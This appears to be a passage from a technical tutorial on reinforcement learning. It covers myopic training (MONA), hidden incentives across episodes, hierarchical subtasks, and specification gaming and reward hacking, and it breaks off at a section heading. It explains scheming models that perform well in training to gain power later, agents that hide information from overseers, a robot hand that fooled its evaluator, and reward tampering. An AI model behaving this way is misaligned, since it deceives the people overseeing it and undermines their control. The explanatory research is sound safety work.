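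The method also depends on where the forecast comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the model finish each loan application and using the resulting score as the approval for the summary. The model again learned to encode nationality, this time for the frozen copy to pick up. The automatic labels for process reward models come from the same kind of completions, so scores based on them don't qualify as approval in MONA's sense. A prediction market could also fail, because traders who noticed the hidden nationality would forecast a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was good. An overseer who waits for the real outcome and computes the approval from it recreates ordinary training.

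Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing the exact forecast with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability of intended behaviour and of hacking, and the difference between the two probabilities served as the approval. For comparison, he took the results of ordinary training and of MONA from data the original team had released.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
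|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The upper two rows confirm the published contrast, but they don't come from an independent repeat of the training. The bottom row is weak evidence for safety, because an agent that mostly fails at the task also fails at the hack. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or brought back the hack. Most of Heath's settings also had only one run.

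### When later episodes influence training anyway

Farquhar and colleagues cut off credit deliberately. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had earlier studied how credit can get past such a cut-off. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. A designer might try to rule out this manipulation by training the system on its immediate score alone, because changing the users raises the score only later.

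Their test for leaks is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. At every step it cooperates or defects, and the reward depends on that choice and on the one before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward, and cooperating always adds 1 to the next step's reward. An agent that maximizes only the present reward should therefore defect, even though steady cooperation earns 0 per step and steady defection earns −½. With γ = 0, training with a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly produced an agent that defects, as intended.

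Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst fifth of them with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. It ranks learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. A learner that has been cooperating earns 0 on that step and one that has been defecting steadily earns −½, so the loop keeps and copies the cooperators. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, yet the populations often ended up cooperating, especially when they were large and the intervals were short.

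Cooperation emerged even at T = 1, when the outer loop uses only a single reward. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, which tends to raise its present reward, so selection favours learners that cooperate. A different outer loop, which maximised the summed reward over T steps, led to cooperation only when T was above 1.

Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with γ = 0 and random exploration on a tenth of the steps kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. If past choices were split equally between cooperating and defecting, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −½. But an agent tends to repeat its last choice, so defecting usually earns −½ and cooperating usually earns 0. This brings Q-learning's value estimates for the two actions closer together and can keep cooperation going.

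As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop no longer favours the cooperator. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in small populations with T = 1.

It didn't work well in their simulated news service, where an article makes users more interested in its topic and affects which types of reader stay. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and mix faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and less accurate ones changed their users less than recommenders trained without population-based training did. The simulation builds in the influence on users,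 so it doesn't measure how strong the effect would be in a real service.

In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the "intuitive episode" from the "incentivized episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the designer calls an episode, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the span over which an action's consequences can influence the training updates. The two may differ even in ordinary language modelling, where predicting one token looks like a one-step task. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that later predictions draw on the model's internal results for earlier tokens, so training also shapes those earlier computations to help with the later predictions.

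### Whether goals stop where the episode stops

Even if the designer ensures that an action's consequences can influence training for only ten minutes, the agent might learn a goal about what happens after that. Carlsmith worries that a model with such a goal might scheme, meaning that it performs well in training in order to gain power for itself or other AI systems later.

His main argument for expecting long-range goals is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes for each mathematics problem may come to want the problem solved, and still want that after the time is up. A model that collects gold coins in ten-minute episodes may learn to want coins only during those ten minutes, or for all time. If it never has to give up coins now for coins later, both goals earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. A model may also measure time in tokens or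 clicks, and a limit in those units might not match the designer's limit in clock time.

On the other hand, training never directly pushes the model toward goals that extend beyond the episode, and it penalizes such goals whenever they reduce reward. If the mathematics model spends its five minutes writing an appeal for someone to solve the problem this century, it receives no reward. Designers can create these conflicts deliberately by offering the model a choice between a few coins now and many later, and training it to take the few. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism, but only until the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model whose goal is to collect coins for all time may take the few coins to preserve that goal.

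Training might also create a long-range goal because a scheming model would score well. Carlsmith doubts that this is easy, since gradient descent makes small changes and each one has to raise the reward. Making a model curious about a slightly more distant future may not raise it. He doesn't rule it out, because intuitions about what many small changes can produce are unreliable. All of these arguments are conceptual. Krueger and colleagues measured which behaviour training selects, but only in very simple learners, so their results don't settle what goals a capable model would form.

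The argument against expecting long-range goals also applies to longer episodes, because rewarding a model for results over a month gives it no more direct reason to care about the distant future than rewarding it for results over five minutes. Carlsmith still expects longer episodes to raise the risk somewhat, because they give the model more practice reasoning about remote consequences.

He is also wary of short episodes in which a supervisor rewards actions that seem likely to have good results much later, as MONA's overseer does. Suppose a company rewards a model for steps that look good for next year's profit. The model may learn only to win the supervisor's approval, or it may learn to pursue the profit itself, a goal that extends beyond the episode. The supervisor may also be unable to tell whether a promising plan will do serious harm in three years, so models with quite different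 long-range goals can earn the same reward. MONA's proof covers only what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could still pursue multi-step hacks for reasons that don't come from this training.

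## Dividing a task into subtasks

The taxi's trip divides naturally into fetching the passenger and delivering them. Each part is shorter, so its rewards come sooner and the credit is divided among fewer decisions. But a policy trained only on the first part isn't rewarded for leaving the taxi well placed for the second. How well a division works depends on where the designer puts the boundary and how much the first part's reward reflects what happens in the second.

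### Options and the reward for running one

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave subtasks a standard form, the option. It has three parts:

- a set of states in which the option may start;
- a policy to follow while it runs;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability β(s) that the option stops on reaching state s.

The option "drive to red", for example, can start on any square, follows the shortest route, and has a β of 1 on the red square and 0 everywhere else. An option can also stop at random, and with β = 0.1 in every state it lasts ten steps on average. White shows that an option is a task as she defines it. The discount on each transition is 1 − β(s′), the interest is 1 in the start states and 0 elsewhere, and the rewards are the same as the environment's.

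A high-level policy chooses among options much as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. The difference is that an option takes a variable number of steps, N. The reward for running it is the discounted sum of everything the agent earns on the way:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_N

Q-learning then needs only a small change. For an option o that starts in s and stops in s′, the update is

Q(s, o) ← (1 − α) Q(s, o) + α [ R + γᴺ max Q(s′, o′) ]

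Suppose the taxi is carrying its passenger, is three squares from the destination, and runs an option that drives there. With γ = 0.9, the drive earns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The Putdown that follows earns 19 under Dietterich's rules, which, discounted over three steps, is worth 0.9³ × 19, or about 13.9. Running the option is therefore worth about 11.1. The reward after an option is discounted by γ^N, where N is the number of steps the option takes. If the software applied γ only once per option, a 30-step detour would reduce the value of the delivery bonus no more than the three-step drive does.

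One such update carries the value of the delivery back three squares, while an ordinary Q-learning update carries it back one. The high-level policy also makes fewer choices. A trip of ten steps may need only four: drive to the passenger, pick up, drive to the destination, and put down.

### Managers and workers

One way to learn an option's policy is feudal reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1993. A high-level policy, the manager, chooses a goal, and a low-level policy, the worker, chooses the actions. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) describes the worker's reward as 1 in the state that matches the current goal and 0 in every other state. This is a pseudo-reward, a reward given only inside a subtask for reaching that subtask's goal. The worker receives it even if the manager chose a useless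 goal, and the manager learns from the environment's reward which goals are worth choosing.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish options from feudal goals by their exit reward, which is the reward given when a subtask ends. For an option, the exit reward can be the value that the high-level policy assigns to the state where the option stopped, so the option learns to stop in states that are good for the whole task. For a feudal goal, the exit reward is 0, so nothing that happens afterwards affects what the worker learns.

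This independence makes a worker easy to reuse. In a game where agents gather different kinds of fruit, the best way to reach an apple is the same for every agent, and only the choice of fruit depends on the agent's preferences. Taylor-Davies and colleagues therefore trained one low-level policy by imitation and used reinforcement learning only to choose goals. Their method earned higher returns than the baselines in this game and one other.

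The worker's independence also has a disadvantage, because some ways of reaching a goal leave the agent better placed than others. Dietterich adds that Dayan and Hinton's algorithm suits one kind of problem and doesn't converge to any well-defined optimal policy. He designed his own method, MAXQ, to have a clear convergence guarantee.

### What a call is worth

A MAXQ subtask consists of a rule for which states end it, a list of the actions it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. The actions may themselves be subtasks, so a MAXQ hierarchy works like a program in which one subroutine calls another. In the taxi world, Root is the whole task and calls Get and Put. Get calls Navigate with the passenger's square, for example Navigate(red), and then Pickup. Put calls Navigate with the destination and then Putdown. Navigate uses the four moves.

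Dietterich splits the value of each call into two parts. If task i calls subtask a in state s, then

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward the agent earns while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion value, is the expected reward from when a returns until task i ends, discounted back to the start of the call to a.

In Dietterich's worked example, the passenger waits on red, one square north of the taxi, and wants to go to blue. The best trip takes one move, a Pickup, seven moves and a Putdown. These ten steps cost 10 and the delivery adds 20, so the state is worth 10. The hierarchy reaches the same number through three nested calls:

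| Call | Reward during the call | Reward after it, until the caller ends |
|---|---|---|
| Root calls Get | −2 | 12 |
| Get calls Navigate(red) | −1 | −1 |
| Navigate(red) calls North | −1 | 0 |

The −2 in the top row is the sum of the second row, and the −1 in the second row is the sum of the third. The total is therefore −1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10. The agent needs to store only the completion values and the expected reward of each single action.

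The split leaves the agent with much less to learn because each part depends on only some of the state. Driving to red takes the same number of moves whether or not the passenger is aboard, so Get and Put can share one set of estimates for Navigate. Those estimates cover 25 squares, four targets and four moves, or 400 combinations, while a flat Q-learning table for the taxi has 500 states and six actions, or 3,000 entries. The agent can also ignore the passenger's destination while Get is running.

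This sum excludes pseudo-rewards. They influence which policy a subtask learns, but if they counted towards V(a, s), Root's estimates would include reward that the environment never gave. Unlike potential-based shaping rewards, they don't have to cancel out, so they can change which policy is best for the subtask. In his experiments, Dietterich gave each subtask a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending in a goal state and a large negative one, such as −100, for ending anywhere else.

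### Best for the subtask, worse for the whole

Any hierarchy rules out some policies. Navigate can't use Pickup, for instance, and once it has started it runs until the taxi reaches the target. The best policy for the whole task may be among those excluded. Dietterich therefore defines two weaker standards:

- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest return of all the policies that the hierarchy allows.
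- A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards and pseudo-rewards, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy. To show how such a policy can be suboptimal, Dietterich uses a maze of two rooms joined by an upper and a lower door. A robot starts in the left room, must reach a goal in the right room, and receives −1 per move. One subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the left room by either door. The other takes the robot from there to the goal. The goal is two moves from the spot just beyond the upper door and six from the spot just beyond the lower door.

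Suppose the robot needs four moves to get through the upper door and two to get through the lower one. The Exit subtask ends sooner through the lower door, so a recursively optimal policy goes that way and needs 2 + 6 = 8 moves in total. A hierarchically optimal policy uses the same two subtasks but goes through the upper door and needs 4 + 2 = 6. The coffee-fetching agent that always goes to the nearest machine makes the same mistake as the recursively optimal policy.

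The right pseudo-rewards would fix this. If Exit received −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for ending at the lower one, the best route from that square to the upper door would score −4 − 2 = −6 and the best route to the lower door would score −2 − 6 = −8, so the robot would take the upper door. But −2 and −6 are the values of the rest of the task, so a designer who knows them has already solved that part. Dietterich describes a method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin that starts from guesses, solves the hierarchy, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy repeatedly isn't always faster than solving the original problem without subtasks.

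A designer can also give a subtask more information about its parent task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ lets the designer pass relevant parts of the state to a subtask as parameters. An Exit subtask that receives the final destination as a parameter can learn to use a different door for each destination. The designer can limit this to cases where it matters, because each added parameter multiplies the number of cases to learn and reduces what other tasks can share.

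Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because it lets the agent solve a subtask without knowing which task called it. Get and Put can share the Navigate subtask only if the agent can do this.

A bad rule for when a subtask ends can do more damage than a poor choice of door. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the right-hand subtask end either at the goal or on leaving the room, as in the definition for the left room. From most squares a door is nearer than the goal, so the best policy for that subtask is to walk back out. The robot then moves back and forth between the two rooms forever. The designer can fix this by counting only the goal as success for that subtask. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make and, in more complex tasks, hard to avoid.

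### A boundary at the pickup

This problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state, because there is nothing to choose between. Dietterich thinks this is why earlier researchers hadn't noticed it. In his taxi world, Get always ends with the passenger aboard and the taxi on the square where the passenger was waiting. White changed the taxi world so that Get can end in several states, by giving the taxi a direction to face and penalizing turns. The extra penalty is 0.05 for a right turn, 0.1 for a left turn and 0.2 for a reversal, and these penalties double with the passenger aboard. Every step also has a penalty of 1, except a successful pickup or drop-off, which has none.

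The taxi starts facing east, with the passenger two squares to the east and one to the north. The destination is four squares south and one west of the passenger. White put a boundary at the pickup by changing the discount there, left the discount at 0.99 elsewhere and computed the best policy for each version:

| Boundary | Where the discount changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| hard | 0 on the Pickup step | delivery at a total cost of 8 |
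| soft | 0.1 on the Pickup step | delivery at a total cost of 7.7 |
| tied to the state | 0 on any arrival at the pickup square with the passenger aboard | no delivery |

With the hard boundary, the taxi drives two squares east, turns left and picks up its passenger facing north. This route has the lowest penalty for reaching the passenger, but the taxi then has to make two left turns with the passenger aboard. The better route has the same number of moves, but includes one more right turn before the pickup, so the taxi arrives facing east and then needs only two right turns to reach the destination. The hard boundary excludes everything after the pickup from the first subtask's return, so the direction the taxi faces at the pickup doesn't affect that return. The soft boundary includes a tenth of the later penalties.

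The published numbers aren't quite consistent. By the stated turn costs, the extra right turn adds 0.05 and avoids 0.2 later, so the better route should cost 0.15 less, which is half the reported difference. A discount of 0.1 would also shrink the later reduction to 0.02, too little to justify the turn, and the taxi should need a discount of about 0.25 to prefer the better route. The costs in the experiment may have differed from those in the description. Either way, later costs affect behavior within a subtask only if enough of them pass through the boundary.

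Tying the boundary to the state fails for the same reason as in White's three-state chain. Once the taxi has picked up its passenger and driven one square away, returning to the pickup square is worth −2.6, which is more than the full trip to the destination is worth. The taxi therefore circles the pickup square and never delivers the passenger.

Removing the boundary isn't a reliable remedy. In theory, the best policy under a constant discount close to 1 should take the better route. But in White's computations, small rounding errors in such a long sum hid the slight differences between directions and led to a worse policy. With several constant discounts, the taxi didn't get close enough to its passenger or destination to finish the job. White suggests that subtasks may help because they let the agent compare actions over a shorter period.

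### Stopping a subtask and switching to another

So far, the end of a subtask has determined both which rewards count towards its return and when the high-level policy may choose again. Liu and Jing use a termination function to determine when a subtask's reward stops accumulating and a separate interruption function to determine when control returns to the high-level policy. Most hierarchical methods use the same function for both, so the agent finishes every subtask it starts. At the other extreme, the agent reconsiders its choice of subtask at every step, while each subtask keeps its own goal and reward.

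The example is a small grid with an obstacle in the middle, so a robot can reach the goal only through a left or a right corridor. Each step gives a reward of −1. The left route takes 12 steps and the right route 14, but each has a random shortcut. Four steps along the left route, the robot has an even chance of being carried two squares further. One step along the right route, it has an even chance of being carried to the far end of the corridor, five steps from the goal. The high-level policy always chooses between two subtasks, each of which is to reach a square exactly five steps away.

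A robot that finishes every subtask can't benefit from either shortcut. The left shortcut carries it one square past its current target, and the right one carries it to the far end of the corridor when its target is halfway along. In both cases it has to walk back. It therefore needs 12 steps on the left and 14 on the right whether or not it is lucky, so its best policy is to go left.

If the same left-going policy chooses a new subtask at every step, the robot no longer walks back after a lucky jump. It needs 10 steps when it is lucky and 12 otherwise, for an average of 11.

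Training the high-level policy for constant reconsideration changes the route itself. The robot now goes right and keeps trying the shortcut. Each further try takes two steps, one away from the corner and one back. With an even chance each time, it needs one further try on average, so the expected cost is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. The four returns are:

| High-level policy | Robot finishes each subtask | Robot reconsiders at every step |
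|---|---|---|
| trained for finishing subtasks | −12 | −11 |
| trained for reconsidering | −14 | −8 |

The difference between −12 and −8 is four steps. One comes from how the robot runs its policy, and three come from what training prepared it for. Changing only the training makes the result worse, because the robot heads for a shortcut that it then can't use.

Liu and Jing prove that, under two conditions, reconsidering the current subtask never lowers the return, since the high-level policy can always pick that subtask again. First, the high-level policy must be optimal for whichever switching rule it was trained with, while the subtasks' own policies stay fixed. Second, the hierarchy must either have only two levels or give every lower-level task only subtasks that the top task could have chosen directly. In a deeper hierarchy without this property, the top task selects a middle-level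 task, which then chooses subtasks according to its own reward. Letting the middle-level task choose more often can lower the top task's return, and Liu and Jing construct an example in which it does.

Letting an agent reconsider its subtask at every step can hurt during training. If the agent drops a subtask before finishing it, the actions that follow come from other subtasks, so the agent never learns whether the abandoned subtask's plan would have reached its goal. The agent also loses the long, consistent stretches of behaviour that take it to new places. In Liu and Jing's experiments, agents that switched freely from the start of training did worse. In their preferred method, the agent finishes each subtask while collecting experience, but updates its high-level values as if it could choose again after every step. Once trained, the agent is allowed to choose again after every step.

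They tested this in a grid of four rooms in which a move had a one-in-three chance of sending the agent to a random neighbouring square. The average number of steps to the goal, over ten trained policies, was:

| Agent | Four options | Eight options |
|---|---|---|
| trained and run with finished subtasks | 48.8 | 28.9 |
| same policies, reconsidering at every step | 41.8 | 23.4 |
| trained for reconsidering | 16.5 | 16.8 |

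With four options, the size of that gain is uncertain, because the policies in the middle row had a standard deviation of 35 steps, against about 2 for the bottom row. The benefit of reconsidering also depends on chance events in the environment, since there is usually little to reconsider if nothing unexpected happens during a subtask. When a simulated four-legged robot had to reach targets, reconsidering raised its success rate from 49% to 72% in an environment with random disturbances, but only from 92% to 94% in the ordinary version. On a running task with two options, the second stage of training for reconsideration raised the average return from 2,257 to 2,269, far less than the variation between runs.

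Dietterich had already found that an agent can learn with subtasks and then choose again at every step, an idea he credits to Leslie Kaelbling. He notes that this takes more exploration, computation and memory, because an agent that may switch subtasks at any time must learn high-level values for every state, rather than only for the states where a subtask can start or stop, which are enough for an agent that finishes its subtasks.

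### Letting the agent find the boundaries

In all of these examples, the designer drew the boundaries. Researchers have long looked for ways for the agent to find them itself. The oldest idea is to identify bottlenecks, which are states that many routes have to pass through, the usual example being a doorway between two rooms. Q-Cut, a method from 2002, treats the agent's recorded transitions as a network and searches for a small set of links that separates one well-connected region from another. The states at those links become subgoals, and the agent learns an option for reaching each one.

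A bottleneck is a plausible place to end a subtask, but finding one doesn't determine how much reward the agent should get for ending there. In Dietterich's two-room maze, the robot went wrong because ending its subtask at either of the two doorways counted equally.

Option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Precup published in 2017, doesn't look for special states at all. The designer chooses only the number of options. The algorithm then adjusts their policies and stopping rules together, by small steps that raise the return of the whole task. In the form that Liu and Jing use, the change to the probability of stopping option o in state s is proportional to

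−[ V(s, o) − max V(s, o′) ]

where V(s, o) is the value of continuing with o and the maximum is the value of the best option available. If continuing is worth −5.0 and the best option −4.8, the bracket is −0.2 and the probability of stopping rises.

The bracket is always negative or 0, because no option is worth more than the best one. Training can therefore make an option stop more often but never directly makes it last longer. Because estimates are always a little wrong, some other option will often look slightly better, and over time options shrink towards a single step, which makes them no different from ordinary actions. The opposite failure occurs when one option is the best everywhere. The high-level policy then always chooses it, the bracket stays at 0, and that option runs for the whole episode while the others go unused.

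Liu and Jing's theorem gives a deeper reason for the first of these failures. In a two-level hierarchy, being free to switch options at every step never lowers the return of an optimal high-level policy, so maximising only the task's return does not favour options that last.

The usual remedy is a penalty c on switching, often called a deliberation cost, which changes the bracket to

V(s, o) − max V(s, o′) + c

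With c = 0.5 and the same values as before, the bracket is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the probability of stopping falls. The agent now switches only if another option is better by more than c. But if c is larger than any difference between options, training makes every option last as long as it can, and the agent goes back to using one option per episode. The penalty doesn't correspond to anything in the task unless choosing takes time or computation. By setting c, the designer again decides roughly how long a subtask should last.

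Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, look for subtasks in what causes what. Their introductory example is a game in which a craftsman needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and earns a reward only for the pickaxe. An agent that acts at random will rarely collect both materials and then craft something. Their method discovers the order of the steps as follows:

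1. The agent plays at random until it has learned to collect the items that need no preparation, here wood and stone. Each subgoal has a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching it. Subgoals that the agent can reliably reach count as controllable.
2. It picks one controllable subgoal, reaches it on purpose and then acts at random, many times over.
3. From these records, a causal discovery algorithm works out which further subgoals have become reachable. Some need all of their prerequisites, as the pickaxe does, and others need only one of several.
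4. The agent learns to reach the new subgoals, adds them to the controllable set and returns to the second step.

An agent can test whether a subgoal matters by reaching it on purpose. In ordinary play, wood and pickaxes might appear together because both turn up late in the game. If the agent makes sure it has wood in some games and none in others, comparing the results shows whether wood helps it get a pickaxe.

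Earlier causal methods chose at random which subgoal to explore next. Khorasani and colleagues instead estimate how much each subgoal affects the final goal, by comparing the agent's chance of success with and without that subgoal achieved, and explore the most influential ones first. They prove that this takes less training than random choice when the subgoals' prerequisites form a tree or one kind of random graph, and they report that it took less training than existing methods in synthetic tasks and in Minecraft.

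The method still needs a good deal of help from the designer. The agent has to observe the relevant facts as separate variables, such as the number of stones in its bag, and the designer has to mark which of them could be subgoals. The method then finds how these candidates depend on one another. The theory assumes that a subgoal stays achieved once reached. This assumption fits skills better than supplies such as wood, which crafting may use up.

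### Why subtasks help

When the agent observes the full state, an ordinary policy can represent the best behaviour as well as a hierarchical one can, so the success of hierarchical methods needs another explanation, and several are plausible. A high-level policy can learn from longer transitions, as in the option update. It can also explore in one direction for longer, and it can choose among meaningful goals rather than single movements.

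*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) separately tested possible explanations for the benefits of hierarchy on simulated tasks of walking, navigation and moving objects. Most of the benefit came from better exploration. Hierarchy did not make the policy much easier to learn, and the hierarchical structure itself added little. When non-hierarchical agents were given exploration methods inspired by hierarchy, they performed about as well as hierarchical agents and were much simpler to build.

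Liu and Jing's results fit this finding, although their experiments weren't designed to test it. Their agents did best when they committed to subtasks while gathering experience and dropped the commitment once they had learned. Agents without a hierarchy failed on the same long tasks, but Liu and Jing trained them with ordinary algorithms, so the failure doesn't show that a hierarchy is necessary. A fairer test would have given those agents the improved exploration that Nachum and colleagues recommend.

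Exploration can't explain all of Dietterich's results, however. He found that MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when each subtask could ignore irrelevant parts of the state. Without this simplification, it did about as well as an earlier hierarchical method or worse. The advantage came from what the designer knew about the task, for example that the passenger's destination doesn't affect how to reach the passenger. In White's version of the taxi world, the destination does affect this, because it determines which way the taxi should face at the pickup.

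## How an imperfect reward leads to unintended behaviour

In the racing game CoastRunners, most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

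The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But the boat earned points each time it hit a target, even one it had already hit, and circling earned more than completing the course normally. The training algorithm therefore worked as it should, and the reward was at fault. Adding only a penalty for collisions might only have made the boat circle more carefully.

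### Where reward and intention come apart

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 cases in which an agent satisfied its specification without doing what the designer wanted. It attributes the boat's behaviour to rewarding an intermediate goal. The targets lie on the way to the finish, but the reward for hitting them isn't a change in potential, so it can alter which policy is best, as a similar reward did for the bicycle that circled its starting point.

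Other failures occur because the designer left a requirement out of the reward. In one of the collected cases, an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. The reward should also have required the red block to be the right way up and on top of the blue one.

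*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test environments for faults of this kind. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a hidden score, which measures what the designers want. In one of them, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, and a box blocks the direct route. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. In the version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route earns a reward of 45 and the longer one 43. The hidden score subtracts 10 if the box ends up in the corner, which leaves 35 for the direct route, but the reward function has no such penalty.

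A reward can also measure the right thing in a way that the agent can corrupt. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that a human evaluator thought it was grasping the object. In the Tomato Watering gridworld, the agent earns a reward for every plant that looks watered. When it steps onto a square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered, so the agent earns the highest reward while the plants dry out. In the extreme case, called reward tampering, an agent changes the stored reward itself. Sutton and Barto's model assumes that an agent cannot do this.

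Bugs in a simulator cause similar problems. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can also make false assumptions about the real world, for example that traffic-routing software has no security holes.

Finally, even a reward that is correct throughout training may not determine what the agent learns, because several goals would earn it. This problem is called goal misgeneralisation, and it needs a different remedy from the other faults.

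### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a proxy reward with a true reward, a reward function that they assume captures the intended objective exactly. For a given environment and set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

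where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner, so leaving the kitchen out of the proxy does not make it hackable.

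Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences between the rooms also depends on their true values. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy gives more reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 in total, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The harmless cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable too. A policy that always cleans just the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A policy that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has a return of 0.5 on both. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

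Two rewards are hackable if a change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, any two rewards are hackable over the set of all stochastic policies unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so one can picture each policy as a point on a map and each reward function as the direction in which its return rises fastest. If the true return rises to the north and the proxy return to the north-east, a step east and slightly south raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Because a stochastic policy can change its action probabilities by any small amount, such a step is possible unless the two directions are the same.

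Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't help, because small steps between them are still possible. A finite list of policies has gaps that rule out such steps. If the list contains at least two policies with different action frequencies, then for any true reward, some proxy is unhackable but neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this kind of restriction, with a guarantee that covers only two policies, the best one for the learned reward and a reference policy.

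The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often training will go wrong. The definition covers every pair of policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. Under this definition, giving no credit for solving climate change would count against a dishwashing reward, although Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive. It argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and state how far the true return must fall before the behaviour counts as hacking.

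### Larger networks and sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how reward hacking depends on an agent's abilities. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a concept differently, and one measured traffic only near a merge. They then varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger networks had a lower true return with five of the nine proxies, and in four of these cases the return fell suddenly as the behaviour changed.

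In one traffic task, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short commutes, but the proxy reward increases with average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars and slowed the other traffic a little, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars all drive at 25 metres per second. If one stops and the other 19 speed up to 28, the average rises from 25 to 26.6, but the stopped car never arrives.

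A designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of this change. Checking that the proxy and true rewards are correlated wouldn't have been enough either, because in most of the environments they remained positively correlated even for the trained agents that hacked the proxy.

A more capable agent doesn't always do worse on the true reward. In Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored higher on both rewards. Whether some other results count as failures depends on what one accepts as the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward by the cost of treatment, though many patients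 would disagree.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

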